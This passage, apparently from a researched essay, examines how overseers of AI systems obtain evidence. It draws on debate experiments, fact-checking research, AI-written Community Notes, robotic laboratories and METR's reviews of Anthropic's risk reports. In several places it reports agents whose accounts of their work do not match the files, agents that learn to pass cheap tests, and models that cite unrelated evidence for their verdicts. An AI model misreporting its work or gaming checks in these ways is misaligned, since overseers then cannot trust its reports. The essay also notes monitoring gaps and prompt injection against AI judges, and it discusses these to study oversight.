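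In a separate study, 192 people questioned a model but had no other source of information. They were right 71 percent of the time, less often than the model itself, which was right 75 percent of the time. Showing them arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging 2022 experiment, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. On general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. A person and a model can do better together than either does alone this way, even if the person never catches the model in a mistake, as long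 as the person knows some things that the model doesn't.

This advantage shrinks as models learn more, at least when it comes from books, but it may last longer when it comes from firsthand observation. A resident who has seen brown water come out of her tap knows something that no model can learn from text until somebody writes it down. Recchia and colleagues tested only textbook-style knowledge, so their results don't show how much firsthand knowledge helps an overseer. In *Confirmation Bias*, the published version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) also caution that their negative results apply to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

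### The experimenters already had the answers

To score a judge, an experimenter needs to know the right answer. For the stories, the question writers supplied the answers, and other readers confirmed them without a time limit. Experts had checked the COVID-19 claims against journal articles, the programming solutions were checked with test cases, and specialists verified the answers on law and surgery. In each case, somebody had found out the answer before the experiment began. The experiments therefore measure how well evidence passes from those who have it to a judge who doesn't, but not how people get that evidence.

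The choice of questions makes this limitation worse. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every reader with enough time had agreed. Rahman and colleagues removed claims that depend on a particular moment, such as case counts, because the correct label might have changed. Both choices make sense for a test with a fixed answer key, but an overseer is most likely to need a new observation when checking claims about current conditions.

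Answer keys also contain mistakes. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters about the answer marked as correct, the debaters called it arguable 10 percent of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3 percent. Since the judges' scores depended on the marked answer, they partly had to guess what the question's author had in mind. Debate can help repair an answer key if the necessary material is available. Elasky and colleagues noticed from debate transcripts that some tests in another set of programming problems didn't match the instructions, and built a corrected set.

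Researchers could come closer to the water case by altering a few sentences in the story before giving it to both debaters, while leaving some traces of the original elsewhere in the text. They could then score the judge's answers against the original story and count how often the debaters found the traces.

A defender of the existing experiments can reply that in many real tasks someone already has the evidence, and the difficulty is getting it to the judge. The experiments give this reply some support. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts in debates between people, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts with human advisers, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Recchia and colleagues' participants could use the whole web and still became more confident in wrong answers. In Flint, too,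 the governor's office was slow to act on evidence from outside experts.

Language models have also read far more than any overseer could. If a judge can reach the right answer after seeing 3.5 percent of a text, the same method might let people check claims that draw on thousands of papers. Sending out more observers would be a poor use of money for this kind of work. None of these experiments measures how much oversight work is of this kind.

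### Judges that look for themselves

An AI judge can also gather evidence that it wasn't given. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has repaired a hospital's booking software and that all the tests pass. A judge that reads only the report may believe it. In a survey, You et al. point out that an agent's account can look complete and still be inconsistent with the files, the database or the running program. A judge with the right tools can open the files, rerun the tests and try to book an appointment. CodeVisionary, one of the systems in the survey, runs the code, analyses it, inspects the interface and searches the web before giving a score.

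For claims about software, this is primary observation. It doesn't require a person, so premise 3 (that people must do the observing) is false for much of the work AI agents do inside computers. Searching the web is less direct, but it may be enough to check whether the dose in a medical answer matches current prescribing information.

Published scores don't yet show a consistent benefit from active checking. A study by You and colleagues compared judges on picking the better of two responses. On RM-Bench, the best judge with an active checking process scored 83.7 percent, against 73.9 percent for the best judge without one. On JudgeBench, the scores were 66.7 and 67.7 percent, and most of the other active judges did worse. All of these judges were small models. The benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of texts, so they only partly test whether a judge can find evidence that is missing from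 the text.

Active judges can also fail in new ways. A search may return weak evidence, or a judge may misread a test result and store the mistake for use in later cases. A file under inspection may contain instructions that take control of the judge, which is known as prompt injection.

### What reviewers saw at Anthropic

People who oversee AI companies have a similar problem with access. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report. It claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Three reviewers from METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in October using Anthropic's internal version of the report.

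Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But as with Flint's results, the fuller version included evidence that the other left out. In this case it was examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

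The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and didn't inspect the monitoring themselves. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts.

In November, METR published two more documents, for which it had much greater access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. The reviewers again agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

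METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers saw much less than the evaluators had. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

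Readers are therefore much like a judge who has a single adviser and sees few quotations, except that METR has not been told to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because readers cannot see that evidence, they cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it differently.

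## How fact-checkers obtain evidence, and how automated systems compare

The oversight experiments scored judges against answers that somebody had already found, but professional fact-checkers have to find the answers themselves, often for claims that nobody has examined before. Their work gives some idea of how often checking a claim requires a new observation and how often searching existing records is enough.

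### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a post in the invented town says that the council is hiding failed lead tests, and thousands of people share it. A fact-checker would first look for the earliest version, because copies may have lost the date, or the post may have started as a joke. She would then ask the author how they know. If the author offers a photograph of a table of test results, she would ask the laboratory for the original and call the water department and the technician. After an editor reviewed her draft, she would publish a verdict and the evidence for it.

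Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents, whose accounts follow much the same order. The sample is small, and people tend to describe their own job at its best, but the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review found similar routines around the world.

For these interviewees, collecting evidence is the core of the job. They want primary sources, such as court documents, official statements, original videos, or the person who seems to have started the claim. A Polish fact-checker working on migration figures goes to the migration officials instead of citing a newspaper that quotes them. A Ukrainian journalist avoids news reports because "media will provide interpretation". Another interviewee checks a dataset's method, the period it covers, and whether anyone has modified it.

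When fact-checkers can't find an answer in documents, they call people. The Ukrainian journalist could not verify one figure herself, so she asked environmental experts whether it was realistic. Publishing their answer creates a new record, but the call doesn't always produce a new observation, since an expert who finds a number implausible may never have measured anything either. A call to the technician is different because she was at the taps and can report what she observed.

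Fact-checkers usually decide on a verdict together. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team must agree before an article is published. An American journalist recalled redoing a fact-check about seven times as the story went through new drafts. Three interviewees prefer free tools because readers can then repeat the check.

The interviewees already used AI to flag claims in live debates, estimate where photographs were taken and pull facts out of long documents. They trusted it less to find evidence. ChatGPT had given the Ukrainian journalist and her colleagues wrong answers about Ukrainian public figures, and a Nigerian journalist said that most AI tools could not understand African accents. The interviews took place in mid-2024, so newer models have probably fixed some of this. Warren and colleagues also point out that automated systems have mostly relied on Wikipedia, news articles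 and existing fact-checks, the kind of secondary sources that the interviewees try to avoid. Better models don't automatically remove this mismatch.

### What a false claim rests on

Relying on what others have already written is a particular problem with false claims, because often nobody has published evidence against them. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, give the example of a claim that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. If this were true, credible sources would probably have reported it. Because it was false, nobody had any reason to write that making the vaccine wouldn't kill sharks. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, refuted the claim by finding out where it came from. The claim wrongly assumed that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

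To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes, a similar site. They excluded 25 that depended on scam web pages, impostor messages or images, and sorted the other 75 by what the fact-checkers had mainly relied on.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found evidence that contradicts the claim outright | 20 | 26.7% |
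| Showed that the claim's own source or reasoning doesn't support it | 35 | 46.7% |
| Traced the claim to a source with no credibility, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Found no trustworthy evidence in its favour | 5 | 6.7% |
| Relied entirely on experts' statements | 1 | 1.3% |

For the 49 claims in the second and third rows (65.3 percent of the total), the refutation works only if the fact-checker has established what the claim is based on. For example, the claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation contains no denial that anyone will spy on bank accounts, so it counts against the claim only once the reader knows that the claim was about that legislation.

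Another claim was that people in the Netherlands were protesting against COVID-19 measures. Suppose a system has only the text of this claim and finds a report of a Dutch protest against gas extraction. If the claim and the report describe the same protest, the claim is false. If there were two protests, the report is irrelevant and the claim may be true. The system can't tell from the two texts which is the case, and if it assumes there was only one protest, it has already assumed that the claim is false. A person can avoid this circular reasoning by checking which pictures the original post used and where they first appeared.

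PolitiFact's article about the sharks put evidence against the claim on the web for the first time. Checking the claim had taken a journalist's work, but afterwards any person or AI system could check it with a search.

### Tracing documents and making observations

Some of this evidence was already public, including the tax legislation and the satirical article behind a claim that a terrorist in Barcelona was a cousin of Barack Obama, so these figures don't mean that two thirds of fact-checks need a new observation. Checking such claims requires tracing them to their sources. A model that can search social media, open links and compare images might do this well, even though the systems of 2022 could not. Experts often helped the fact-checkers find and discuss evidence, but Glockner and colleagues found that expert statements alone decided only one case in 75.

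Tracing claims to their sources can also expose some of AI's most visible mistakes. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), by November 2026 a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content. Anyone with access to the case law can check whether a cited judgment exists.

Tracing has limits, however. One claim in the study put illiteracy in Morocco at 90 percent among rural women and 55 percent among all women. No comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers rejected the claim because it relied on a decade-old report from USAID, the American aid agency. This showed that the claim lacked good support, but to find the actual rates, someone would have had to survey Moroccan women.

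The sample probably also understates how often observation is necessary, because fact-checkers pick claims they expect to be able to check. The Nigerian journalist said his organisation meets weekly to look for trending claims that are "fact-checkable", and a claim about taps that nobody has tested might not be chosen. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that PolitiFact and Snopes also work mainly on English-speaking countries with plenty of public documents. The overseer of an AI system has less choice, since users ask about whatever they like.

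The distinction between tracing and observing isn't always clear either. Fact-checkers sometimes rely on e-mails, which no search engine would have found. Two of the research collections of fact-checkers' evidence contain only freely available pages, so anyone who studies fact-checking through them will overestimate how much of it is tracing.

### Evidence from after the claim

Published fact-checks stay on the web, so a test that uses old claims can easily reveal the answer to the system. This flaw, called evidence leakage, occurs when the system receives evidence that did not exist when someone made the claim. Glockner and colleagues looked for it in MultiFC, a large collection that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google search results. At least 69.7 percent of 16,244 false claims appeared to come with leaked evidence, such as a snippet from a second fact-checking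 site or a Pinterest page that called the story fake news.

The researchers then trained a small language model to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the search snippets alone, without the claims. It scored 59 out of 100 where evidence had leaked and 23 where it had not. They also checked 100 claims for which their automatic method had found no leak. Thirty-two did have leaked evidence, and only 15 had any original evidence against them. Forty had evidence in their favour, most of it misinformation.

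A larger and more recent test shows how much a finished fact-check helps a model. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked, and asked for one of PolitiFact's six grades, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the answers with macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without outside information, standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and models that reason at length before answering did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page, did worse with search than without it.

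When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, scores rose by 233 percent on average, and the best reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is access to the right information, and that they reason about it well enough once they have it. The increase is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. In 98 percent of cases, the six summaries given to a model included the one about the claim it was checking, so the model could copy the verdict. Web search had a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46 percent of its checks, and the summaries raised its score by only 0.16.

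All 15 models are now outdated, and current ones would probably search better. But if they still found PolitiFact's article, an overseer would learn little from that about new claims. DeVerna and colleagues note that they did not test breaking news.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to measure how much evidence published after a claim helps a model check it. They removed material from fact-checking sites and dated the remaining pages where they could. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged each claim twice, once with evidence from any date and once with only the pages they could date to before the claim. On 2,513 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with web evidence, the model was 84.4 percent accurate with evidence from any date, 6.3 points higher than with only the earlier pages.

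Much of that gain came from having any evidence at all. For 54 percent of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no page they could date to before the claim, and the gain on those claims was 9.0 points. On the rest it was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight. Leakage of later evidence made almost no difference on a second collection, QuanTemp++, because 91 percent of the pages the model read had passed the date filter anyway.

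The 54 percent overstates how often the world's records can't settle a claim, because many pages, especially on social media or behind paywalls, have no date that a program can recover. The collection also contains only the evidence that its makers picked out. Lu and Setiawan think it is more important to know how often good evidence exists before a claim spreads than how good any one system is. If such evidence usually doesn't exist, no system restricted to existing pages can do well on new claims.

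A model can also answer from memory. Without any evidence, the same model was right 75.3 percent of the time on AVeriTeC, and it had probably read about many of these events during training. When Lu and Setiawan replaced the names of people and places with placeholders, the share of true claims that it recognised fell from 42 to 13 percent. An older model, whose training data ended before nearly all of the events, showed no such fall.

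This makes it harder to tell whether a model based its verdict on the evidence it cites. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences that support it, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information". Off-the-shelf models often kept their verdict and cited an unrelated sentence, or none. This does no harm when the model remembers the answer correctly, as with the claim that Queen is a British rock band from London, but a model has no memory of this week's lead readings. Deng and colleagues reduced the problem by training models on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without it, so that they learned to withhold a verdict when the evidence was missing.

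Some newer tests guard against leakage. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a Japanese benchmark that accepts evidence only from an approved list of accountable sources and excludes two fact-checking sites. Other tests deliberately supply the verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition whose organisers give each system a claim, its verdict and a set of sources, and ask it to write the fact-check article. A fact-checking organisation could use such a tool to save time on the last stage of its work.

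### Wrong verdicts with complete evidence

Missing evidence is only one reason for wrong verdicts. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated the causes by first making the evidence almost impossible to miss. A small model, with 9 billion parameters, checked 293 claims from three standard collections against tiny evidence stores that contained only what human annotators had selected. Of the 228 claims that had evidence, the model received all of it for 226. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the model had the complete evidence.

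Some of the errors were almost clerical. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. The program applied another rule, meant for claims about who said what, to a claim that 35 percent of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", because it misread "states" as a verb.

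Four errors relate to Glockner and colleagues' point about sources. In each, the evidence showed that a claim had started on a satirical or fabricated news site, so the annotators had marked it as refuted. The model's answer was that the passages did not establish whether the event had happened. This is strictly correct, since an invented story can happen to be true. Most fact-checkers would still call the story false, because its known origin leaves no reason to believe it. Pavlíček and colleagues treat the choice between these standards as a matter of policy.

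The researchers then replaced the tiny stores with the full collections, which held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, tens of thousands of archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On AVeriTeC it dropped to 36 percent, below the 66 percent that a system would have scored by always answering "refuted". Only 39 of the 99 claims that cited web pages had all of those pages in the archive, so missing documents probably explain part of the drop.

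For 65 of the claims, the right answer was "not enough information". The system gave that answer for 49 of them with the tiny stores, but for only 14 with all of Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject and wrongly drew a definite conclusion for 48 of the 65. This failure matters more for oversight because, as Warren and colleagues had pointed out, an automated system must recognise that evidence is missing before it can tell a fact-checker what to ask for.

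These results come from a small model, and the researchers had used the same claims while building their system. They also gave identical evidence to ten models with up to 122 billion parameters. Each model answered "not enough information" in 8 to 38 percent of the cases where annotators had reached a clear verdict, and larger models weren't consistently better. None of the ten is close to the strongest models of 2026. The closest available figures for those come from a Vectara leaderboard, which *GauntletScore* cites. As of October 2026, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI made claims unsupported by the document they were given in 6.5 to 19.2 percent of cases. Sending out more observers would not prevent mistakes of this kind.

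### Notes by volunteers

Professional fact-checkers can't keep up with everything that circulates online. On X, volunteers try to cover some of what fact-checkers miss through a programme called Community Notes. They propose short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note widely only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, analysed 664,000 English notes from 2021 to early 2025. At least 5 percent linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7 percent among notes that raters found helpful and 1 percent among those they found unhelpful. Volunteers were more likely to cite fact-checkers on health and science, and on posts tied to a conspiracy theory or another broad narrative. Claims tied to such narratives are hard to answer in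 a few lines, so a link to a long article is useful.

The paper concludes that successful community moderation "heavily relies" on professional fact-checkers, whose funding has become less secure. Seven percent seems low for that conclusion, although counting links misses cases where a volunteer learned something from a fact-check but cited another page. Notes depend much more on ordinary reporting. An earlier study that Borenstein and colleagues cite found that 55 percent of the links in notes led to news sites. MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X* reports a Bloomberg analysis of 1.1 million notes in which journalists were the most cited sources. Volunteers would lose far more of their material if newsrooms stopped reporting than if fact-checking sites closed.

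### Notes by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI systems write notes alongside people, but that only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. By November, the journalism magazine CJR counted eight bots that contributed about 10 percent of notes (*X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers*, 2025). Miller, Baxter and colleagues report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a single system, X's own Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes that raters approved for wide display in June 2026. They run the programme at X and are therefore describing their own product, but they have published its code.

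The Community Writer uses two versions of the company's Grok model, which search the web and X and can open images and video. A further check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a photograph is old, for example, the cited page has to contain the same photograph. The writer can decline to propose a note when it can't find good enough sources. This is tracing, and it is much closer to what Glockner and colleagues found human fact-checkers doing than to what the systems they criticised in 2022 did. But the writer can't phone a witness, and a false page planted for search engines to find could mislead it. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), an evaluation of seven months of data by the think tank R Street, recommends that the US government keep funding the research that fact-checking depends on.

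According to Miller and colleagues, the number of notes that X displays each day grew by 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived. On 42 percent of the posts with an approved note, only AI had proposed one. The researchers take this as a sign that people saw the AI's note and found it good enough, though some volunteers may have stopped competing with a faster writer. AI can't be the whole explanation, because the number of human writers was already falling. Indicator, an online publication, counted 30,000 to 40,000 a month through 2024 and a decline for most of 2025.

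On another 30 percent of posts with an approved note, only people had proposed one. Miller and colleagues write that human notes often do well on topics that are changing quickly or need "nuanced awareness". A field experiment suggests something similar. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Among raters in the political centre, the AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher for helpfulness. The advantage was clear on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources already exist, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

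Thirteen percent of the AI notes were widely displayed, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this gap at least partly to timing, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. When they counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes again did slightly better.

Both studies measure raters' opinions of notes, and raters can be wrong about claims they cannot check. Raters also see draft notes before approval. In October 2025, according to CJR, a draft note wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted a message based on it, which he later deleted. Thousands of people who had been in the crowd could have corrected the note from memory.

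X has since given such people a more direct way to contribute. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature from February 2026 in which Grok drafts a note and revises it using contributors' ratings and written suggestions. Someone who was at the protest could tell Grok when it took place, but Grok and the raters would then have to decide whether to believe a stranger's claim to have been there.

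## Which observations machines can make themselves

Anyone in the crowd at the Boston protest could have dated the MSNBC video, but so could a camera with a trustworthy clock. Premise 3, that people must make the observations overseers need, looks too strong for facts like a video's date.

An overseer who wants to rely on an observation needs four things:

- access to the scene, which for lead means getting a bottle under the right tap after the water has stood for six hours;
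- a reliable instrument;
- independence from the AI system under judgement, because a system that can choose or alter the readings can choose its own grade;
- somebody answerable for the result, whom the overseer can find, question and penalise if it is false.

People and machines already share the work of observation. Nobody can see or taste lead in water at 15 parts per billion, so a laboratory machine measures it, while a technician goes into the house and signs the form.

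### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton want to replace raters' opinions with measured results, which can come from everyday life. A language tutor's reward could be the student's exam result, and a fitness assistant's could combine the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than a rater who has only read it. Using measured results would also help overseers, since a persuasive answer would get no extra reward if the advice failed.

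The cake example also shows a limit, because a person has to taste the cake. Silver and Sutton count such reports, along with reports of tiredness or headaches, as signals from the environment, so their scheme still relies on people for some observations. Some of the other signals they list are easy to corrupt. An agent rewarded for likes or sales might earn them with false claims. Silver and Sutton propose using people's feedback to adjust which signals count, though they accept that this is not guaranteed to work.

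### Laboratories that run overnight

Laboratories provide the best recent evidence for their view. In February 2026, Smith, Wong and colleagues described connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). The task was to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein in an extract of bacteria instead of in living cells. GPT-5 wrote recipes, robots mixed them in 384-well plates and measured how brightly each well glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds over six months, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the best published one, and yielded 27 percent more.

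Each plate used to test GPT-5's recipes included positive and negative controls and purified protein to calibrate the readings, and each recipe filled four wells. The researchers wrote these requirements into the software that checked GPT-5's designs, so the model couldn't leave out a comparison that made its recipes look worse. These checks gave the measurements a good deal of independence from GPT-5, so nobody had to trust its opinion of its own recipes or stand beside the plate.

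People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests, including preparing and loading the chemicals. In some early plates, results for the same recipe varied by more than 40 percent. After GPT-5 flagged this in its notes, the researchers changed several chemical stocks, and typical variation fell to 17 percent. They also switched to better DNA and cell extract after the third round, so GPT-5 wasn't the only cause of the later improvement.

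The headline cost in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) comes from tests in 2-millilitre tubes, and people ran at least some of them by hand. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in the robots' wells, probably because less oxygen reaches the wells. OpenAI acknowledges that the work covers only one protein and still needed experienced operators.

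Other laboratories have built similar loops. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes the Swedish university's robot scientist, which identifies open questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a common standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment. At the quantum computer maker QuEra, an agent using the standard wrote a controller that returns a laser to its exact frequency 99.3 percent of the time without human help. At Genentech, though, researchers had to explain to Claude that foam in the protein samples was a physical fault and not a software bug. Anthropic says Claude makes such mistakes because it learns about the physical world through text and images.

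Textbook knowledge doesn't ensure skill with laboratory instruments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a test in which agents operated an atomic-force microscope. Agents that answered questions about the subject well didn't reliably operate the microscope well, and some departed from their instructions.

A machine can sometimes catch its own false result if the experiment includes the right comparison. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a screen involving the protein myoglobin in which Google's AI agents appeared to have found a better molecule. Added controls showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The agents then changed their design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers continued to review the plans and supervise the robot.

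Outsiders found the problem with the analysis at the A-Lab in Berkeley. Chemistry World reported that the lab's researchers announced in 2023 that its robots had made 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London raised serious concerns about the analysis, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton proposed that they examine it together. The lab had x-rayed its products, and part of the dispute was whether the x-ray patterns identified the compounds. According to Briefly, which summarises a later correction in *Nature*, a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four undecided. The correction also clarified that "new" meant new to the lab's prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

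Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely. Checking the science may be harder to speed up. In *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality*, the blogger kevinbdsouza imagines a lab that can properly test five candidates while an agent proposes 500. Most of the agent's feedback then comes from quick, cheap tests, and the agent may learn to produce whatever passes them. This can happen even though all the feedback comes from real experiments.

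### Thermometers and satellites

A network of thermometers can meet all four requirements with very few people. *U.S. Climate Reference Network after One Decade of Operations* (Diamond, Karl and colleagues, 2013) describes stations with three thermometers each, so that if one drifts, comparing it with the other two reveals the error. Technicians visit about once a year, a government agency is responsible for the data, and no language model influences the readings.

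With three lead sensors under each sink, a failing sensor would be detected because its readings would differ from the other two. Comparing readings wouldn't show that a plumber had fitted all three behind a water filter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a similar case in which a laboratory sensor has lost its calibration but still gives a plausible number.

Satellites can photograph places that inspectors may not enter, but learning what the images mean often takes a visit. In *Combining Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Predict Poverty* (2016), Jean, Burke and colleagues trained a program to estimate living standards in five African countries from daytime images. It explained up to 75 percent of the variation in living standards between places, and could make estimates for villages that no interviewer had visited. But its training relied on household surveys,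 in which interviewers had asked families what they owned and consumed. If a subsidy put metal roofs on poor homes, the estimates could become wrong, and the most direct way to find out would be another survey.

An image can also be out of date. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers press reports in which US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. The US military was using Palantir's Maven software to help strike targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that the software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

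If outdated information was the cause, someone or something needed to observe the building again, and a drone might have done that as well as a person. The system reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike. But a person who approves a target from an old record adds judgement, and perhaps accountability, without adding any new observation of the target.

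### What it took to judge a scan reader

People may need to make many observations to evaluate a machine that reads images well, as breast screening shows. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening methods. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. In the other, software rated each scan's risk, and one radiologist read most scans while two read the riskiest. Earlier results from the trial showed that using the software this way reduced the reading workload by 44 percent.

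The scans alone couldn't show whether screening worked better with or without AI, because a scan with a missed cancer is classified as healthy. The researchers had to follow the women for two years and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. With AI, screening found 338 cancers and another 82 appeared later, so it caught 80.5 percent of the 420. Without AI, screening found 262 and another 93 appeared later, so it caught 73.8 percent.

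Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and this calculation counts them as successes. Fewer interval cancers would be better evidence of a benefit. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but only 175 of the 106,000 women had interval cancers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The software could read a scan in moments, but women had to come to the clinic, radiographers had to position them, and pathologists had to examine tissue. Robots may eventually do some of these jobs, but they couldn't have shortened the two-year wait. Silver and Sutton point out that a drug designed with AI still needs real-world trials, and they think this kind of delay may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

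### Agents that call, file and hire

Reporters and statisticians make many of their observations by asking people questions, and software can do that too. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 percent more job offers, and 17 percent more of them were still in the job a month later. Of those offered a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. However, job applicants have a strong reason to cooperate, while a water official with something to hide may hang up.

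An AI agent could also file records requests like the ones that exposed how homes were chosen in Flint. US federal law lets "any person", including a company, make such a request, so software can do nearly all the work as long as a person or company is named as the requester.

An AI agent that needs to see a place can pay someone to go there. On RentAHuman, a website that drew press attention in 2026, agents can advertise jobs for people, inspect the evidence they submit and release payment. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 advertised tasks, all but one of them from that site. Of these, 378 required physical action. Requesters asked for a photograph as proof in 289 tasks, but for proof of the worker's location in only 83, so at least three quarters of the physical tasks included no request for proof of location. More than half of the listings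 had already been cancelled, so they provide little evidence about completed work. Only 72 had a label identifying the requester as an agent or bot.

Hiring a worker gives an agent access to the invented town's kitchens, but makes the observations less independent. An agent that writes the worker's instructions and decides whether to pay can influence what the worker reports. The agent also can't tell from a photograph of a tap whose tap it is.

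A council meeting on video is easier for an AI system to observe, because it can hear everything that a reporter in the public gallery would. Prospect's *AI is the media's chance to reinvent itself* suggests that such systems could cover every council meeting and court case, which local papers have been unable to afford. The article is more critical of X Stories, a service in which Grok writes news items from almost 500 million posts a day. The service does no real verification and leaves no article that anyone could later correct or archive. Even when a council meeting is on video, the council controls the camera, and an official who knows why two rows are missing from the lead table is unlikely to explain it while being recorded.

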